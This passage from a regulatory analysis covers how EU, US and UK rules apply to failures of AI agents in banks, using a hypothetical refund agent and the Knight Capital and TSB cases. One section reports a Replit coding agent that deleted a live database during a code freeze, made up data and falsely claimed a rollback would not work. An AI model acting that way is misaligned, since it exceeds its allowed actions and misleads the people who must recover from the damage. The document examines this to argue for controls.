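Going back to the old model stops new errors, but it doesn't recover the second refund from a customer who has spent it or restore a deleted document. A useful fall-back plan for an agent has to cover its actions as well as its software. The bank could hold large refunds for a few hours before sending them and, instead of letting the agent delete documents, have it move them to a store where staff can retrieve them for a month. Neither precaution depends on how the model works, and together they would have helped with the €1.9 million and the 800 customers who lost documents.

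### Failed changes and the Knight Capital penalty

Banks had trouble with IT changes long before they used AI agents. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a seminar summary from a European forum on financial regulation, quotes an official who said that 38% of banks' major incidents relate to IT change. The summary does not name the official or explain the calculation, and an incident can relate to a change without resulting from it. Outsiders cannot check the number against the ESAs' annual figures, because the five broad root causes used there do not include change. The number is still a good reason to treat an agent's failure after an update as an example of a common problem.

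The best-known penalty for a failed change concerns Knight Capital, a US broker that sent orders to stock exchanges automatically. According to an October 2013 enforcement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, Knight installed new code on the servers that routed its orders in the days before 1 August 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a trading function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started running the old function.

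The old function no longer counted the orders it had filled, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about four million trades in 154 stocks in roughly 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers run the old function as well.

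The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of the loss, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC applied its market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that limit the financial risk of their trading. It criticised Knight for having no control that compared its orders with its capital limits, inadequate procedures for installing and testing code, and no guidance for staff on responding to a serious fault. It did not need to explain how automated trading differs from human trading or find that Knight meant to break a rule.

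Like Knight's router, the refund agent can repeat a mistake quickly, with no control to stop it before money is paid out. On this precedent, a regulator could sanction the bank for having no limit on payments and no working alert, and it would not help the bank that the software made the decisions. The precedent is less useful for the update itself. Knight's own technician made the faulty installation, and Knight could have compared the code on eight servers line by line. The bank didn't install anything, and comparing two versions of a language model that way would reveal very little about how they decide refunds. Knight also broke a rule written for one specific danger. The market access rule requires a broker to keep direct and exclusive control of its risk limits, with narrow exceptions, while DORA's general duties are less exact about where the limits must be placed.

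### When the agent makes the change

Agents also change other systems. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. The incident is well documented because the user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, published his exchanges with the agent as they happened. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent had also made up data. After the deletion, it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data by rolling back.

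Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its process for restoring data, and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing their code.

Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 already requires financial firms to keep live systems separate from those they use for development and testing. If a bank's coding agent changed a live database during a code freeze, as this one did, the supervisor would not need a rule about AI. The agent requested, approved and carried out the change by itself, contrary to the requirement that whoever approves a change be independent of whoever requests it and carries it out. A code freeze that exists only as an instruction is also a poor control. A technical lock on the live database would have stopped the agent,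 as it would a careless employee.

The agent's false statement about the rollback deserves more attention than it gets. In an emergency, staff turn to the nearest expert, and here that was the agent that had caused the damage. A bank that relied on its agent to explain a failure could choose the wrong fall-back or none at all. Article 17 helps by requiring recovery procedures and responsibilities to be set out before the change, provided that people can follow the procedures without the agent.

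### US guidance on models, from 2011 to 2026

Banks use change control to check whether someone has altered a system, and model validation to check whether a model does its job. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the OCC issued joint guidance on validation, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve reference, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. All three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

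Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, compares the two versions.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates | Only complex methods of this kind, leaving out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
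| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| Review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Models from vendors | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and contingency plans | An understanding of the model, monitoring and analysis of its results |
| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or OCC, and generally above $1 billion in assets at the FDIC | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
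| Legal force | Not binding, but written in terms of supervisory expectations | Expressly unenforceable |

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Other kinds of AI model remain in scope, so the guidance covers a conventional AI system that scores loan applicants but not an agent that reads their applications and acts on them.

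An agent never fitted the older definition well. A credit model might estimate a 4% chance that a borrower will default, and the bank can later compare such estimates with the actual default rate. A refund agent reads a complaint, sends money and deletes a file. The 2011 definition was broad enough that one could argue the refund amount is a quantitative estimate, but the deletion is an action, not an estimate. Roval AI makes a similar point about an agent that uses fifteen interfaces, writes to two databases and sends three emails to produce what the guidance would treat as one output.

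The methods in the guidance suit an agent better than the definition does. The agencies divide validation into three parts. A bank examines a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what happened. It also monitors the model in use for effects from new products, clients or market conditions. Those effects would include the changes in customer behaviour that change control misses.

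Conceptual soundness is difficult to establish for a language model. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Hsu compares conventional models to mechanical watches with fixed gears, but finds the workings of generative AI extremely hard to interpret, which makes mistakes harder to correct. The 2026 guidance accepts comparison with other models where examining the theory is impractical. Outcomes analysis is easier, since staff can check a sample of the agent's decisions by hand.

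Neither version would necessarily have prevented the refund bank's loss, even with agents in scope. A yearly review would have been very unlikely to fall within the 30 hours after the update. Under the 2026 guidance, validation generally takes place before a model's first use, but the guidance leaves open when an updated model counts as a new one. It also lets the bank decide how often to monitor a model based on its importance. A bank that produced monthly monitoring reports could have followed the guidance and still lost the €1.9 million.

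### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, a little under seven months after the exclusion, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners, the staff who inspect banks. The OCC described it as the first guidance on how examiners should probe banks' use of AI, according to the Reuters article *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026).

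US Executive Order 14434, published on 2 October 2026, introduced "Super Intelligence" as the official term for what federal law calls artificial intelligence. In the title, the OCC uses it for those technologies and for their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", not for machines cleverer than people. An old system for spotting card fraud would qualify, although the framework is mainly meant for generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

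The OCC's framework groups sixteen components into six "pillars". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes each.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Question for the refund bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do, which data it may use and when a person must step in | Had the bank written down whether the agent could delete documents? |
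| Risk | The consequences if the agent's output or action is wrong | Had it considered the effect of thousands of wrong refunds? |
| Control | Human approval, validation, data, privacy, compliance and security | Which refunds needed a person's approval? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who answers for it | Who was responsible for it at 02:00 on Monday? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from a failure | Could staff suspend the agent and keep paying refunds? |
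| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did anyone last test them? |

Several of these ideas fit agents much better than the 2011 guidance did. The OCC suggests that a bank may define an agent's permitted uses before deployment and again after a material change. Model risk principles remain useful, but the bank may adapt the scope and frequency of its checks to how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary and how much it relies on models that others continuously update. Monitoring may cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance. An agent that handled 99.9% of refunds correctly could still be failing badly if some of its errors deleted customers' documents.

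The OCC also distinguishes between a person "in the loop", who reviews and approves an action before it happens, and a person "on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The refund bank had no one in the loop for ordinary claims, and for 30 hours it effectively had no one on the loop.

To decide how strict its controls should be, a bank may rank each use of AI by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight, and the "transfer of agency", which is how much deciding and acting the bank has handed to the system. Other factors include whether people can reverse an action and how much the system has permission to do. Given this ranking, it is odd that the April guidance excludes both agentic AI and simple rule-based software. Either exclusion would leave out a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, even though the OCC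 now considers such an agent potentially riskier than a sophisticated drafting tool.

The refund agent would rank high under this method. It moved money without approval, acted for a service with 90,000 users, and took some actions that could not be reversed. The OCC suggests that such uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct oversight, more independent validation and stronger recovery arrangements.

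Almost all of these suggestions use "may" or "could". The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and does not require banks to define how much AI risk they will accept. The framework creates no enforceable standard, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Schroeder notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance anyway. They have a reason to, since the framework gives them most of the questions an examiner might ask.

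An examiner who found that the refund bank had ignored the framework could not formally criticise it for that alone, because the OCC's rules on supervisory guidance forbid formal criticism or enforcement action for failing to follow guidance. The examiner would have to identify a breach of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice", the general standard in US bank supervision. The April guidance expressly preserves action on either ground.

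The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes how supervisors escalate their response to a bank's problems. For a minor shortcoming, they may only record an observation. For a real deficiency, they send the bank's board and managers a confidential "matter requiring attention", which directs the bank to fix it, or a more urgent version if the problem is serious. If the deficiency is bad enough, they can lower the bank's supervisory rating or begin enforcement.

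### Hong Kong and smaller banks

In 2026, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, also published a paper relevant to agentic AI. Lai (2026) reported in late November, in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, that the industry had welcomed the paper but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult.

Since 2019 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's high-level principles on AI, which cover AI applications in general, have asked banks to validate AI models rigorously before release and keep reviewing them in use. A supervisor applying these principles has less need to decide whether an agent is a "model" in the older statistical sense. The burden falls on small banks, which rarely employ teams of validators. US agencies have largely spared such banks by aiming the April guidance at those with more than $30 billion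 in assets, and the OCC wants its examiners to adjust their work to a bank's size and complexity. But a small bank that rents a refund agent from the same developer as a large bank receives the same update at 02:00 and has fewer staff to notice it.

### Whether the old categories failed

One reading of the US events is that the old category of models could not accommodate agents. Three agencies with fifteen years' experience of model risk decided that their main guidance on models should not cover agents. For more than six months they offered only a footnote directing banks to their own governance. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argues that every department, from procurement to internal audit, must now update its assumptions, and asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical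 processes without first making a phone call. The agencies had also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". In July the consultancy note *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (CRA, 2026) still described the request as planned.

Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes the opposite view. It argues that the agencies left agents out because the technology was moving too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks' other duties continued throughout. Sullivan & Cromwell also conclude that agents remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. On this view, the gap was only in the guidance, and the OCC filled it within seven months without new law.

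The second reading is right about the law. A US bank whose agent paid refunds twice in June 2026 could have faced action for an unsafe practice, just as it could have in March. The 2011 guidance had never been binding either. But the document that filled the gap was written specifically for AI, and its sixteen components cover matters such as agents' permissions and continuously updated models. General duties gave the OCC its authority, but its examiners still needed AI-specific guidance to know what to look for. The framework is also the OCC's alone, so it does not guide the examiners of state-chartered banks that the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervises.

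The first reading is right that "model" was too narrow a category, but this is weaker evidence against existing rules as a whole. Limits on access, separate test systems, independent approval and caps on payments apply to agents with little difficulty, and most of them would have reduced the loss in the refund case. The exception is an update that the bank never sees, a problem that a better definition of "model" would not have solved.

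General duties also depend on supervisors being willing to enforce them before anything goes wrong. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the two agencies have adopted new standards for warnings and enforcement, to direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. Until it causes a loss, an untested model update is only a failure of process. An EU supervisor who found one could immediately cite Article 9 of DORA. A US examiner might have to show that it threatened the bank's finances, and a loss the size of the refund bank's would be negligible for a bank with more than $30 billion in assets.

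## Customer protection and named managers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the EU AI Act, and the FCA does not want one for finance. The FCA relies mainly on two sets of rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, who are mostly individuals and small businesses. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires a firm to name the person responsible for each part of its business. When an AI agent fails, the FCA can therefore look first at the harm to customers and then at the conduct of the manager responsible.

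### The refund case under the Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, the Duty has applied to products on sale. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, fair value, clear communication and customer support. The FCA judges a firm by what a prudent firm in the same business would have done, so one bad outcome does not prove a breach.

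If the refund bank served UK customers, it would have a weak argument that nobody could have foreseen the errors that began at 02:00 on Monday, even though the developer had not said what it was changing. The bank could not have predicted these particular errors, but it knew that developers update models and that an agent with the power to refuse refunds could refuse valid ones. A prudent bank would have prepared for those risks.

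The customers the agent refused suffered the clearest harm, because they lost €0.4 million that the bank owed them. The bank could also harm the customers the agent paid twice if it took the money back without warning and left some of them overdrawn, so the Duty affects how it recovers its €1.9 million. The 800 customers whose documents the agent deleted might need them to prove a claim, and the bank could hardly reject a claim for lacking them.

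The Duty also goes further than DORA's reporting rules because a firm that finds it has caused customers foreseeable harm must put the matter right, with compensation where appropriate. It should do this even for customers who have not complained. Customers cannot sue a bank simply for breaching the Duty, but they can take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it.

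The Duty has no equivalent of DORA's numerical thresholds, which makes it better suited to slow failures. If the agent wrongly turned away 4,000 customers over three weeks, the bank would have a problem under the Duty even before complaints arrived, because it must monitor customer outcomes. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) summarises an FCA review of how firms do this. The FCA lets smaller firms use a short list of indicators if they can show how they find and deal with harm. For the refund agent, two useful indicators would be the share of claims it refused and the share of refusals that staff overturned on review.

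The FCA's general rules do less than DORA to ensure fast reporting. They require a firm to tell the FCA about serious problems immediately but, unlike DORA, set no timetable.

### Who would answer at the bank

The senior managers regime has applied to banks since March 2016. The FCA runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. Senior managers need the regulators' approval before they take up their posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The "certification" in the name refers to less senior staff whose fitness the firm itself must check every year.

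To penalise a senior manager for the firm's breach, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

There is no senior manager post for AI, so responsibility for an agent falls to the managers in charge of the work it does. At the refund bank, several people might have to explain their conduct.

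| Senior manager | Decision in question | Evidence of reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Head of retail banking | Letting the agent settle disputes without approval | Limits on payments, and a record of why the bank chose them |
| Chief operations officer | Renting a model that could change without notice | Tests after updates, alerts, and a way to switch the agent off |
| Chief risk officer | Accepting the arrangement as safe enough | Written challenge before launch, and later checks |
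| Chief executive | Dividing responsibility among the others | A document showing who was in charge of the agent |

The most awkward result for the bank would be if the head of retail banking and the technology department each believed the other was watching the agent. The regime exists largely to prevent such gaps in responsibility. A senior manager can delegate work, but only to an appropriate person, and must then oversee that person. An agent is not a person, so a manager who gives it a job remains responsible for that job.

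Albu reports that the FCA expects the same of firms whether they buy a system or build it themselves, so renting the model would not change any of this.

### TSB's failed migration

The best UK precedent is a failed computer migration at TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new system that SABIS, a technology company in the same Spanish-owned group, had built and would run. The records arrived intact, but the system failed immediately. Customers had trouble using branches, telephone banking, the website and the app, and TSB did not return to normal until December. It received more than 225,000 complaints and paid £32.7 million in compensation.

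The regulators' penalty notices give the following sums. Each penalty includes a 30% discount for settling.

| Penalty | Before discount | After discount |
|---|---|---|
| FCA fine on TSB, December 2022 | £42.5 million | £29.75 million |
| PRA fine on TSB, December 2022 | £27 million | £18.9 million |
| PRA fine on Carlos Abarca, April 2023 | £116,600 | £81,620 |

TSB paid £48.65 million in fines, about one and a half times what it paid its customers. Only the PRA fined Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, and his fine was less than 0.2% of TSB's.

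The regulators found that TSB had organised and controlled the project badly and mismanaged the risks of its supplier. They did not need a rule about data migrations to reach these findings. The Consumer Duty did not exist in 2018, so the FCA relied on older principles about running a business with skill, care and proper control.

Abarca's case is closer to the refund case. SABIS depended on dozens of subcontractors, and its written confirmation that it was ready was based partly on what it expected them to deliver. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised SABIS adequately, including by getting enough assurance that SABIS was ready. It did not expect him to inspect the code himself.

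A manager who relied on a developer's general assurances about quality when letting the refund agent run would be in a similar position. But TSB chose its migration date and could have postponed it, and SABIS belonged to the same group. The refund bank had no such influence over its developer.

The case also took a long time. Regulators fined TSB four years and eight months after the migration, and Abarca almost exactly five years after it. TSB was already compensating customers by then, so the sanctions did more to warn other managers than to help anyone whose account had failed.

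### From refusing new rules to publishing guidance

The FCA had already decided against AI rules when Parliament took up the subject. In late 2025 it gave evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which examines financial policy and regulators. *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), a commentary by the law firm BCLP, described the FCA's position as an attempt to balance innovation with consumer protection and financial stability.

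In its January 2026 report, the committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what happened, which it thought exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers should have about the systems in their charge. It did not ask for an AI law. Later that month, Davidson (2026) reported similar calls from lawyers in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*. The lawyers thought that gaps in the rules could leave managers answering for AI failures.

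Meanwhile the FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives, to review how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), which opened the review to comments in January, called it premature to recommend major changes to regulation or law. The review was therefore unlikely to propose an AI rulebook.

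*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, found the overall framework "sound", including the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime. The review received 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing how the regime holds managers accountable. This is limited support for the regime, because firms rarely ask for stricter rules and many would have been pleased to avoid new ones. Firms wanted clarity. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, asked for it on behalf of large banks, insurers and investment firms in its response, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*.

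Mills wanted the FCA to change how it works. The review describes five roles people can have, from operator, who uses AI as a tool, to observer, who watches while AI acts continuously within agreed limits. As people move towards the observer role, accountability becomes harder to trace.

Three of the review's seven recommendations bear directly on agent failures. Mills wanted the FCA to secure and adapt the "perimeter", the legal boundary around activities that need its authorisation. Mills also wanted it to follow the shift to more autonomous systems and adapt its frameworks. According to *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, this includes clarifying how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply. The third recommendation was that the FCA build its own AI tools to find patterns across firms, which might include agents failing at several banks because of the same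 model update.

On 19 October 2026, ten weeks before the committee's deadline, the FCA published the promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026). It is a web page of examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the FCA's supervision of firms and its testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the page's three subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The page also warns firms against "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

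Lawyers disagree about whether it is the comprehensive guidance the committee requested. David Rundle of BCLP complained that it "shines little light on regulatory expectations" (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Investment Week, 2026). Latham & Watkins found it more usable and advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples. The examples help banks that use AI in similar ways, but they are less useful to a manager who needs to know how many wrong refunds are too many.

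Firms may not have long to work this out. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected AI failings at more than 200 companies and that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement. These lawyers advise firms for a living, and their forecast does not describe any sanction.

### What the FCA expects of agents

On 24 November the FCA added a page on agents, addressed to technology companies and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. According to Albu's summary, a firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its system has, what risks this creates, and which controls would manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". The refund bank could not have shown that it had such controls, because none worked for 30 hours.

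The FCA also told firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and where the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities it would take on by doing so. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that separate consumer guidance describes ways to limit an agent, such as approving each payment or setting limits in advance. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 30 November 2026) reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

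For technology companies, the main question is when an agent needs authorisation. The FCA's answer depends on what the agent does, even if the business calls itself a technology provider. The activities it names include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. For an assistant on a customer's phone, the boundary would probably fall as follows.

| What the assistant does | Does its provider need permission? |
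|---|---|
| Explains in general terms how a mortgage works | Probably not |
| Reads the customer's bank accounts and reports on spending | Probably, because this is an account information service |
| Recommends a particular investment to the customer | Probably, because this is financial advice |
| Introduces the customer to a lender | Probably, because this is credit broking |
| Sends payments from the customer's bank account | Probably, because this is a payment service |

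A company can cross the boundary by updating its product. If an assistant that only explained mortgages were changed to recommend lenders, its provider would have to reassess its regulatory position before releasing the update. The FCA has said it will use its powers against anyone offering regulated services without authorisation, but it cannot move the boundary, which Parliament sets.

Through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the FCA has also worked on agents with the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (which enforces data protection law) and Ofcom (the communications regulator). Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes a paper the forum published in March 2026 on how agents might develop. Shortly before the FCA's November page, the forum followed it with a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers.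 Financial Institutions News reports that the four regulators agree that agents fall within existing regimes. The joint statement does not give any of them new powers, though, and a single personal agent could concern all four. If it shared a customer's bank details and then bought the wrong insurance, the customer might not know which regulator to contact.

### Whether "reasonable steps" means anything when the model keeps changing

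Mills himself raised the main objection to this approach when he asked what reasonable steps a manager can take if a supplier's model changes weekly. A manager could lose their career for failing to meet a standard that nobody has defined. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, pointed out that Mills had not answered his question, and CMS thought it was still open after the review. *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide from the recruitment firm FD Capital, noted that no enforcement case had set a precedent either.

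Some firms had called it unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA replied that it is reasonable to expect senior managers to understand them. The FCA does not appear to mean that a head of retail banking must understand how a language model works internally. On its November page, the FCA asks about autonomy, risks and controls, and a manager can learn about all three by asking staff and reading test results.

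This is a good reply for the obvious controls. Limiting payments, keeping an off switch and testing the agent on old claims are sensible whatever changed in the model. Weekly updates make the testing more frequent, but it can still take little staff time. A bank that ran 300 old claims through the agent after every update would run 15,600 a year, and staff would need to examine only those the agent got wrong. The bank in the refund case had done none of this, so its managers would struggle to claim that the standard was too vague for them to have known better.

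The reply is less convincing for a bank that did test. Suppose the bank ran its 300 claims within an hour of learning of each update, found no errors, and still refused 2,000 valid refunds because the new model mishandled a type of claim missing from the test set. Perhaps the manager should have insisted on 3,000 test claims, or kept a person checking refusals for a week after each update, but neither the Duty nor the senior managers regime sets a number for either. A regulator would decide whether the manager had done enough only after the loss, when the missing type of claim looked obvious. The regulator would have to prove that the manager acted unreasonably, which gives the manager some protection.

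The FCA spoke to about 140 firms in 2025 and acknowledged that it is a "challenge" for them to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fits the firms' own risk limits, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). A manager who cannot get information from a developer can still decide whether to let the agent act without it, and after the TSB case a regulator would probably look closely at that decision.

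So the objection is stronger against fining an individual than against correcting or fining the bank. The FCA can require a bank to improve its controls without deciding whether any manager fell short. It could also make "reasonable steps" clearer by publishing its reasoning in its first few cases about agents, but if those cases took as long as the TSB case, a decision about a failure in December 2026 would come in 2031.

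### Firms and agents outside the rules

The Duty and the senior managers regime do not cover the developer in the refund case, because selling a model to a bank is not a regulated activity. The FCA's January paper states that the regulator "is not responsible for wider oversight of AI or model providers". Under these two regimes, the FCA could press the bank about the 02:00 update but could not act against the developer. The UK has separate powers over critical third-party providers, which the next section covers.

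Providers of general-purpose assistants can also fall outside regulation if their products stop short of regulated activities. Research for the Mills Review found that about 26% of UK adults trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few knew that formal routes to redress would not apply. Someone who acted on a bad answer from one of these tools might have no regulated firm to complain about, although the same answer from a bank's assistant could breach the Duty. The FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of such answers, backed by safeguards. Disclaimers may stop some people from relying on bad answers, but they do not compensate people who do.

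Agents that customers run themselves are the hardest to fit under existing rules. A person who installs a free agent on a laptop and gives it access to a bank account is managing their own money, which needs no authorisation. If the agent pays £900 towards a £90 gas bill, there is no provider with a duty to that customer and no senior manager to hold responsible. The customer's bank is still a regulated firm, but it only carried out an instruction that appeared to come from its customer.

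UK payments law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. Legislators wrote the rule with stolen cards and passwords in mind, where someone other than the customer clearly made the payment. If a customer authorises an AI agent to spend £90 and it spends more, the customer would say they had authorised only £90, while the bank would say they had authorised the agent. The FCA has asked banks to decide what consent they need before they accept an agent's instructions. Until they do, whether the customer gets a refund may depend on the account's terms.

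## Agents and models as outsourced services

Banks outsourced computing, payment processing and call centres long before they used AI models from outside suppliers. For all of these services, financial regulators hold the regulated firm responsible for the tasks it outsources. Under Article 28 of DORA, a bank that uses a technology supplier remains fully responsible at all times for complying with financial services law. UK regulators take the same position. In the refund case, customers would not have to work out whether the bank or the developer caused a wrong refusal, because the bank is responsible either way.

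The principle also burdens a company that cannot see inside the model or control when it changes. DORA deals with this by requiring banks to obtain contractual rights from their suppliers and by letting EU authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly.

The supplier rules cover digital and data services that a company provides on an ongoing basis. A bank that sends every claim to a developer's model over the internet receives such a service. A bank that downloads a freely available model and runs it on its own computers probably does not, at least from the developer. That bank has no supplier to contact if the model fails, but it also avoids unannounced changes to the model.

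### Before the bank signs

Before a bank signs a contract for a technology service, DORA requires it to establish whether the service will support a critical or important function, assess the risks, look for conflicts of interest and check that the supplier is suitable. The bank must also tell its supervisor in good time about any planned contract that supports such a function. Processing refunds is probably such a function, so the refund bank should have told its supervisor about the rented model before the agent handled its first claim.

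In *Frontier AI and DORA*, the law firm Goodwin expects banks to question model developers about how they manage development and deployment, where their models fail, how they report incidents and which cloud companies they depend on. The refund bank mainly needed to know how often the developer updated the model, how much notice it gave and how long it kept old versions available. An information security certificate would not have covered any of that.

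Under Article 29, the bank must also consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on the same company for other critical work. If the bank used one developer's model to decide refunds, look for fraud and answer customers' questions, a bad update could disrupt all three at once, and the fraud check might miss errors it was meant to catch.

The bank must then enter the contract in a register of all its technology suppliers, marking those that support critical or important functions. It reports new arrangements to its supervisor at least once a year and hands over the full register on request. After the refund failure, supervisors could search these registers for other banks that rented from the same developer, but they would still have to ask each bank which version it used.

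### What the refund bank could demand from the developer

Article 30 lists terms that every contract for technology services must contain, and adds stricter ones for critical or important functions. The table shows how these terms apply to the refund bank.

| What the bank wants on Tuesday | With the terms DORA requires | If the contract does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the incident | The developer must assist, free or at a price agreed beforehand | Ordinary customer support |
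| An account of what changed | The developer must report developments that might materially affect the agreed service | No clear right |
| Access to the developer's records | The bank or its auditor may inspect, and copy critical documents on site | No right |
| The old version of the model | Only if the contract promises it | Only if the developer still sells it |
| Time to move to another supplier | The developer must keep providing the service for an adequate period | Probably up to 30 days, because the EU's Data Act gives customers of online services a right to switch |
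| Repayment of the €1.9 million | DORA does not require it | A claim under general contract law, if any |

The developer's duty to report changes may not cover replacing a model. DORA expressly requires a supplier to give advance notice if it plans to change where it processes data, but has no express rule for replacing a model. The duty to report changes covers developments that might affect the supplier's ability to meet "agreed service levels". If those levels measured only speed and availability, the developer met them throughout the 30 hours, because the model answered every request promptly.

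DORA requires precise targets for the quality of a critical service as well as its quantity, so the bank could have asked for more. The contract could require, for example, that the model decide at least 98% of 300 agreed test claims correctly. An update with a lower score would clearly breach the contract. But a developer with thousands of customers cannot easily predict how an update will affect each one's agent. A simpler term would require the developer to leave the bank's version unchanged until the bank had tested the next one, and to give a fixed period of notice before retiring the old version.

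The bank and its supervisor must have unrestricted access to the supplier for audits, although the parties can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. DORA requires the bank to verify that its auditors have the skills to audit complex technology. For the refund failure, the most useful evidence would be the developer's record of its changes and its pre-release test results.

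DORA requires the contract to let the bank leave if its monitoring finds circumstances that could alter the supplier's performance, including material changes. The bank must also have a tested plan for leaving without disrupting its business or harming service to its customers. For a refund agent, that could mean a second model the bank has already tried on old claims, or enough trained staff to settle urgent claims by hand. Either would also have helped at 08:00 on Tuesday, when the bank had to stop the agent while customers were waiting for money.

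No term on DORA's list makes a supplier pay for the losses it causes. Software suppliers often limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the refund bank paid €200,000 a year for the model, it could recover at most about a tenth of the €1.9 million under such a limit.

If the bank had signed a contract without the terms DORA requires, it could not use DORA to demand them from the developer afterwards. Articles 28 to 30 bind the bank, and a developer that no authority oversees owes only what its contract and general law require. The supervisor could criticise the bank for signing. The bank might also have to file its final incident report, about a month after the failure, without knowing what had changed in the model.

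### How the EU chooses critical providers

The EU authorities can also oversee a supplier directly, as a critical third-party provider. Under Article 31, they must consider all of the following:

- the damage to financial services if the supplier suffered a large-scale failure, given the number and size of the firms it serves
- the importance of those firms, including how many are large enough to matter to the whole system
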